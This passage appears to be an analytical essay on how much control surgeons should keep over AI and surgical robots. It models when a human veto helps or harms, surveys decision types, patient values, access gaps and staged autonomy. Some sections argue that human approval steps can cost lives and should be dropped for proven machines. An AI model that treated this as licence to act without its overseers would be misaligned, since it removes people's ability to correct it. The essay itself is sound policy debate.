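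In a November 2026 experiment reported in STITCHES's *The surgeon in the loop* (2026), 19 surgeons judged mock AI incision suggestions on still frames from gallbladder operations. They rejected 39.4% of the wrong suggestions (d) and 23.1% of the correct ones (f). If d and f take these less favourable values, the break-even rates rise to about 5.5% and 0.6%. However, h could be very small here, because a surgeon who rejects a good incision line may cut safely somewhere else.

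The harm from a wrong veto, h, also depends on what the surgeon does next. Looking at the duct again from behind takes a minute, while removing only part of the gallbladder raises the patient's risk of a bile leak. The veto is therefore more worthwhile when the system makes it easy to ask for a better view.

*Artificial Intelligence and the Ethical Foundations of Cardiothoracic Surgery* argues that nobody can judge the ethics of a medical AI from the model's performance alone, because people and software make the decisions together. The formula supports this, since two hospitals with the same software could have quite different values of d and f. But the formula leaves out the option of the surgeon doing the step without the machine, which is better whenever the machine does it worse.

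### Rare errors and urgent decisions

The share of errors that people catch, d, probably falls as the machine improves and errors become rarer, although the calculation so far treats it as constant. *The digital scalpel* compares the problem to autopilots, which made flying safer but left pilots less able to notice when the system went wrong. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Surgery and Surgical Training* warns that repeatedly accepting AI recommendations can turn a surgeon's reasoning into "passive confirmation".

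Suppose d falls from 60% to 10% as the machine's error rate falls from 10% to 0.1%. With H at 100 times h and f still at 5%, the results for 10,000 actions would be:

| Machine's error rate (p) | Share of harmful actions stopped (d) | Harmful actions stopped | Harm prevented | Harm from wrong vetoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60% | 600 of 1,000 | 60,000 | 450 |
| 1% | 30% | 30 of 100 | 3,000 | 495 |
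| 0.1% | 10% | 1 of 10 | 100 | 500 |

At an error rate of 0.1%, the veto now does more harm than good. If the person had stayed alert enough to stop 60% of errors, the veto would have prevented 600 units of harm and still been worth having.

A person who has stopped paying attention may also block fewer sound actions. If f fell in proportion to d, wrong vetoes would cause only about 83 units of harm in the last row, and the veto would still help a little. But a delay that caused just one-hundredth of h in harm per action would add 100 units and wipe out that benefit. An inattentive supervisor does little good or harm, so the harm from even a brief wait for approval can outweigh the benefit of the veto.

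Delay does much more harm during heavy bleeding. Suppose H is 10 times h and each wait for approval does harm equal to half of h. The break-even error rate then rises from 0.8% to about 9%. If haste also cuts d from 60% to 20%, it rises to about 27%. Under those assumptions, even a machine that was wrong one time in five should act without waiting for approval.

Software can check some actions without a noticeable delay. *An Open-Source Robotics Research Platform for Autonomous Laparoscopic Surgery* (Rodriguez, Mazza and colleagues, 2026) describes a safety controller that checks each movement a trained model proposes and passes on only the safe ones. This kind of check suits errors that a rule can define, such as moving too far or too fast. But it can't replace the surgeon's judgement about whether the scissors are around the right duct, because a smooth, gentle cut through the wrong one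 would pass the check.

### Five decisions

The model covers reversibility (through H) and time (through c). It doesn't cover how far a decision depends on what the patient wants. All three matter when deciding what to hand over:

| Decision | Can the team undo it? | Time available | Depends on the patient's values? | Arrangement the arguments favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to operate | Only before surgery starts | Usually hours or days | Heavily | Patient and surgeon decide; AI advises |
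| Cutting a duct or artery | No | Usually minutes beforehand | Little | Surgeon approves each cut |
| Routine suturing | Usually, stitch by stitch | Ample | Little | Machine follows an approved plan; surgeon checks the result |
| Sudden bleeding | Pressure yes, a clip sometimes, burning no | Seconds | Little | Surgeon for now; a proven machine could apply pressure at once |
| Changing the goal of the operation | Often not | Usually minutes | Heavily | Surgeon decides within what the patient agreed to |

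**Whether to operate.** Accuracy alone gives limited support for a human veto, because wrongly refusing an operation can be as harmful as wrongly performing one. If the two harms are equal (H = h), the veto does more good than harm only when the AI is wrong more than about 8% of the time. The better reason to keep the decision with people is that the patient has to live with the result and can say what risks are acceptable.

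For an irreversible cut, requiring a surgeon's approval beforehand does much more good than supervision during the cut. Suppose 0.5% of a robot's proposed cuts are harmful and H is 100 times h. Over 10,000 cuts, a surgeon who reviews each one beforehand and stops 60% of the harmful ones prevents 3,000 units of harm, measured in h. Wrong vetoes cause about 500 units of harm, and a delay equivalent to a tenth of h per cut adds another 1,000, leaving a net benefit of about 1,500 units. A surgeon who can intervene only once the scissors move might stop a sixth as many harmful cuts, preventing 500 units. That surgeon would also be too slow to block most good cuts, so the harm from intervening would fall to about 80 units, leaving a net benefit of about 420.

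**Routine suturing.** A surgeon can usually remove a bad stitch and replace it. If H is only twice h and the burden of each approval is a tenth of h, the veto is worthwhile only when more than 12% of stitches are harmful. STAR needed more than one attempt for about a third of its stitches, but a missed stitch that the robot redoes is seldom harmful. But a leak from the finished join in the bowel could be very dangerous, so it makes more sense to approve the plan and then test the whole join than to approve every stitch.

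Surgeons should handle sudden heavy bleeding for now, because no team has shown that a learned robot can. Still, the danger of delay makes sudden bleeding look like the best case for letting a machine act alone. A sensible first step would be to let a robot press on the bleeding point, which is easy to reverse and gives the surgeon time to decide on a clip or electric current. Either of those could damage a duct hidden under the blood. Implanted heart defibrillators are a precedent for automatic emergency treatment. They deliver shocks without human approval because a patient whose heart has stopped pumping can't wait.

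**Changing the goal.** A surgeon operating to remove a gallbladder may find what looks like cancer. The choices could include taking a sample and stopping, or doing a much larger operation that the patient never discussed. If waiting is safe, the surgeon can close, wake the patient and ask. Neither the surgeon nor the machine has permission to skip that conversation, however accurate the survival estimate.

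### Reasons that don't depend on accuracy

Many arguments for human control would no longer hold if AI became good enough. For example, *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethical Foundations of Cardiothoracic Surgery* reports that five language models tested on heart surgery scenarios scored 0.92 out of 1 for understanding the scenario but only 0.51 for patient safety. Those scores were a good reason not to let the models decide, but the best of them, OpenAI's o1, is now two years old, so that reason may not hold for long.

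The patient's values are a more durable reason to leave some decisions to humans. Suppose a thyroid cancer has stuck to a nerve that controls the voice. The surgeon can cut the nerve to remove all the visible cancer, or leave a trace of cancer and save the nerve. An AI might estimate the chances of recurrence and hoarseness better than any surgeon, but a singer and a retired accountant could reasonably make different choices given the same odds.

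Surgeons can also misjudge what a patient wants, and an AI with a full record of the conversations before surgery might predict it better. This argument therefore doesn't prove that the surgeon should choose. It supports asking patients beforehand about the choices most likely to arise, so that whoever or whatever decides during the operation follows their wishes.

Chappell and Teven (2023), in *How Should Surgeons Consider Emerging Innovations in Artificial Intelligence and Robotics?*, argue that surgeons should respect a patient's preference for the standard operation even if the AI-assisted one is better. This seems right, because competent adults can refuse treatments that would help them. But respecting consent also counts against a rule that a human must always be in charge. Such a rule would override the choice of a patient who would rather have the machine alone because it injures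 fewer people.

Another argument concerns answerability, which means that someone can explain what happened and take responsibility for it. In *Rapid AI Integration in Surgery Raises Safety and Governance Concerns*, Jacobs (2026) says patients must understand who or what is operating and who is accountable if something goes wrong. Jacobs, a trauma surgeon, writes that seeing his surgeon immediately before and after his own major surgery was a great comfort.

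His experience is a good argument for having a surgeon who knows the patient, explains the operation and answers questions afterwards, but it doesn't show that this surgeon has to approve every movement. He also says robot-assisted surgery has reached Level 4, which is true of experiments at most. None of the robots Lee and colleagues found on the US market was above Level 3.

A surgeon can be formally responsible for an operation without being able to explain any of the decisions made in it. The South China Morning Post's *Robotic surgery is here to stay* calls human supervision of autonomous machines a "fig leaf". If a robot asks for approval 200 times in an operation, the surgeon will probably stop thinking about each request. Surgeons can only answer for decisions they really made, so ten requests at important points may be better than 200.

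### Where there is no surgeon

Comparing a robot with a surgeon doesn't apply to patients who can't get a surgeon. *Evolving surgical teams* cites an estimate that the world needs 143.1 million more operations a year than it performs. Even in the United States, only 12% of the 335,000 stroke patients a year who could benefit from a thrombectomy get one, according to ARPA-H's *Autonomous Interventions and Robotics*. In this procedure, a specialist passes a thin tube through the blood vessels to the brain and removes the clot.

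About 295,000 eligible patients therefore go without the procedure every year. More than half of Americans live over an hour from a hospital that can do it. ARPA-H says every 10 minutes of delay adds 39 days of disability. If that rate holds over longer delays, an extra hour adds nearly eight months of disability.

In the veto model, requiring a surgeon's approval where there is no surgeon blocks every action, good or bad, so d and f are both 100%. The rule then reduces harm only if

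p·H > (1 − p)·h

where h is now what the patient loses by going untreated. Suppose a botched procedure does twice as much harm as a successful one does good. The rule would help only if the robot botched more than a third of its procedures. A robot that botched a quarter of them would be far worse than any specialist and still better than nothing.

This is the best argument for full autonomy, but an autonomous robot is often not the only option, because a specialist can operate remotely. Fierce Biotech's *ARPA-H launches program to fund autonomous stroke-treating robots* describes a demonstration in which an operator in Florida removed a clot from a human cadaver in Scotland. Jacobs mentions a surgeon in London who removed the prostate of a patient in Gibraltar, more than 1,000 miles away.

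Remote surgery helps more with distance than with a shortage of surgeons. A specialist can cover several hospitals without travelling, but each operation still needs a surgeon from start to finish. The connection can also fail, so a robot that could safely finish or pause a procedure by itself would make remote surgery more practical. Remote surgery and autonomous robots may therefore complement each other.

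Supervised autonomy has a similar limitation. Krieger says it could relieve the pressure on surgeons as the population ages, and Rodriguez and colleagues also cite a shortage of surgeons as a reason to automate parts of operations. But a surgeon who has to watch the robot all the time can't treat anyone else. SRT-H was slower than an expert, so supervising it at that speed would take the surgeon longer than operating. Robots would ease the shortage only if one surgeon could supervise several operations, or if less specialised doctors could supervise them.

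Poorer countries may not be able to afford the robots, which Jacobs says often cost more than $1 million each, plus maintenance. Margaux Masson-Forsythe, who directs AI at the Surgical Data Science Collective, asked in Chicago Booth's article whether under-resourced hospitals first need better cameras, better instruments and more clinicians. An operation also requires anaesthesia, nursing and care afterwards, none of which a robot surgeon provides.

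Patients without access to a surgeon are also easier to exploit. *Evolving surgical teams* warns of "ethics dumping", in which companies test products in poorer countries without following the stricter rules of their home countries. A fair trial there would compare the robot with the best care that could realistically be provided, and would leave the local hospital with treatment it could afford to continue.

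Strokes in wealthy countries are a better first case. Delay does great harm, the task is well defined, and hospitals there already have scanners and emergency staff. But if the robot punctured a blood vessel in the brain, there might be nobody on site who could repair it, so the robot would have to be especially good at recognising when to stop.

Any such robot is still years away. Endovascular Today's *ARPA-H Funding Will Support Teams to Advance Robotics Stroke Interventions* (2026) reports that ARPA-H chose seven teams in August 2026 and will spend up to $175.3 million over five years. Five of the teams are building stroke robots that travel through blood vessels. After five years, these teams must demonstrate full autonomy, but only in realistic models, animals or cadavers.

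### If the AI becomes better than surgeons

The most serious objection to human control is that it could eventually lead to deaths. Suppose a robot working alone caused major bile duct injuries in 0.1% of gallbladder operations, and the rate rose to 0.15% when surgeons could overrule it. With 750,000 operations a year, letting surgeons overrule the robot would lead to 375 more injuries annually, and those patients could reasonably question why the rule existed.

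One reply is that it is very hard to know when the AI is good enough. To show with 95% confidence that a robot's rate of harmful errors is below the 0.08% break-even rate, researchers would have to observe about 3,600 actions in a row with no harmful error. Those actions would have to include difficult cases, and a software update could make the result out of date. This difficulty is a reason to wait for evidence, but not to reject it once it exists.

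A robot that is better than surgeons on average may still be worse in some cases. If surgeons could recognise those cases, they could keep the veto only for them. In the veto model, this means keeping it only where p is high. But surgeons may overrule the robot in the wrong cases, so a hospital would have to check whether their vetoes help.

Human supervisors could also protect future patients, because a surgeon who noticed something odd after a software update could report it. Donoho considers monitoring after deployment the most critical safeguard. This is a good reason to have people monitor the results, which they can do without approving each action.

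These replies justify caution while the evidence is weak, and a human veto where people demonstrably add something, but not permanent human control of every step. A veto that made a row of stitches worse would be hard to defend, because the patient cares only about the result. But when the choice is between preserving a patient's voice and slightly lowering the risk of cancer, the patient's wishes still matter even with a better prediction.

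### Expanding autonomy in stages

Krieger compares surgical robots to cars, which gained cruise control and lane keeping long before anyone tried to remove the steering wheel. *Evolving surgical teams* likewise expects surgeons to choose which steps to delegate, depending on their own experience, the difficulty of the case and the patient. In terms of the veto model, a staged plan could measure the unknown quantities before relying on them:

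1. The AI makes recommendations that nobody in the operating room sees. Researchers compare them with what the surgeon found and how the patient did, which gives a first estimate of p.
2. The AI proposes steps and the surgeon approves them. Reviewers check the rejected proposals to estimate f, and simulations with planted errors provide an estimate of d.
3. The machine performs easily reversible steps alone, such as holding tissue aside or placing stitches.
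4. The machine makes irreversible cuts without approval only if large studies show that the veto no longer helps.

The car comparison also shows the main weakness of this approach. A driver whose car steers itself nearly all the time has to stay alert while doing almost nothing, which people are bad at. Surgeons could face the same problem if robots did most of the work but occasionally needed a human to take over. It may therefore be safer to hand over a few steps completely than to hand over nearly everything and ask the surgeon to keep watch.

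Hospitals may also be tempted to move through the stages too fast. *AI in the OR* (Congdon, 2026) reports concerns that hospitals will put the number of patients treated ahead of surgeons' judgement. A hospital sees every day that approvals make operations longer, but an injury that an approval would have prevented might occur only once in several years. The decision to drop an approval step should therefore be based on injury data from many hospitals, and each hospital should restore the step when it changes its cameras or software, until new tests show that the robot still works.
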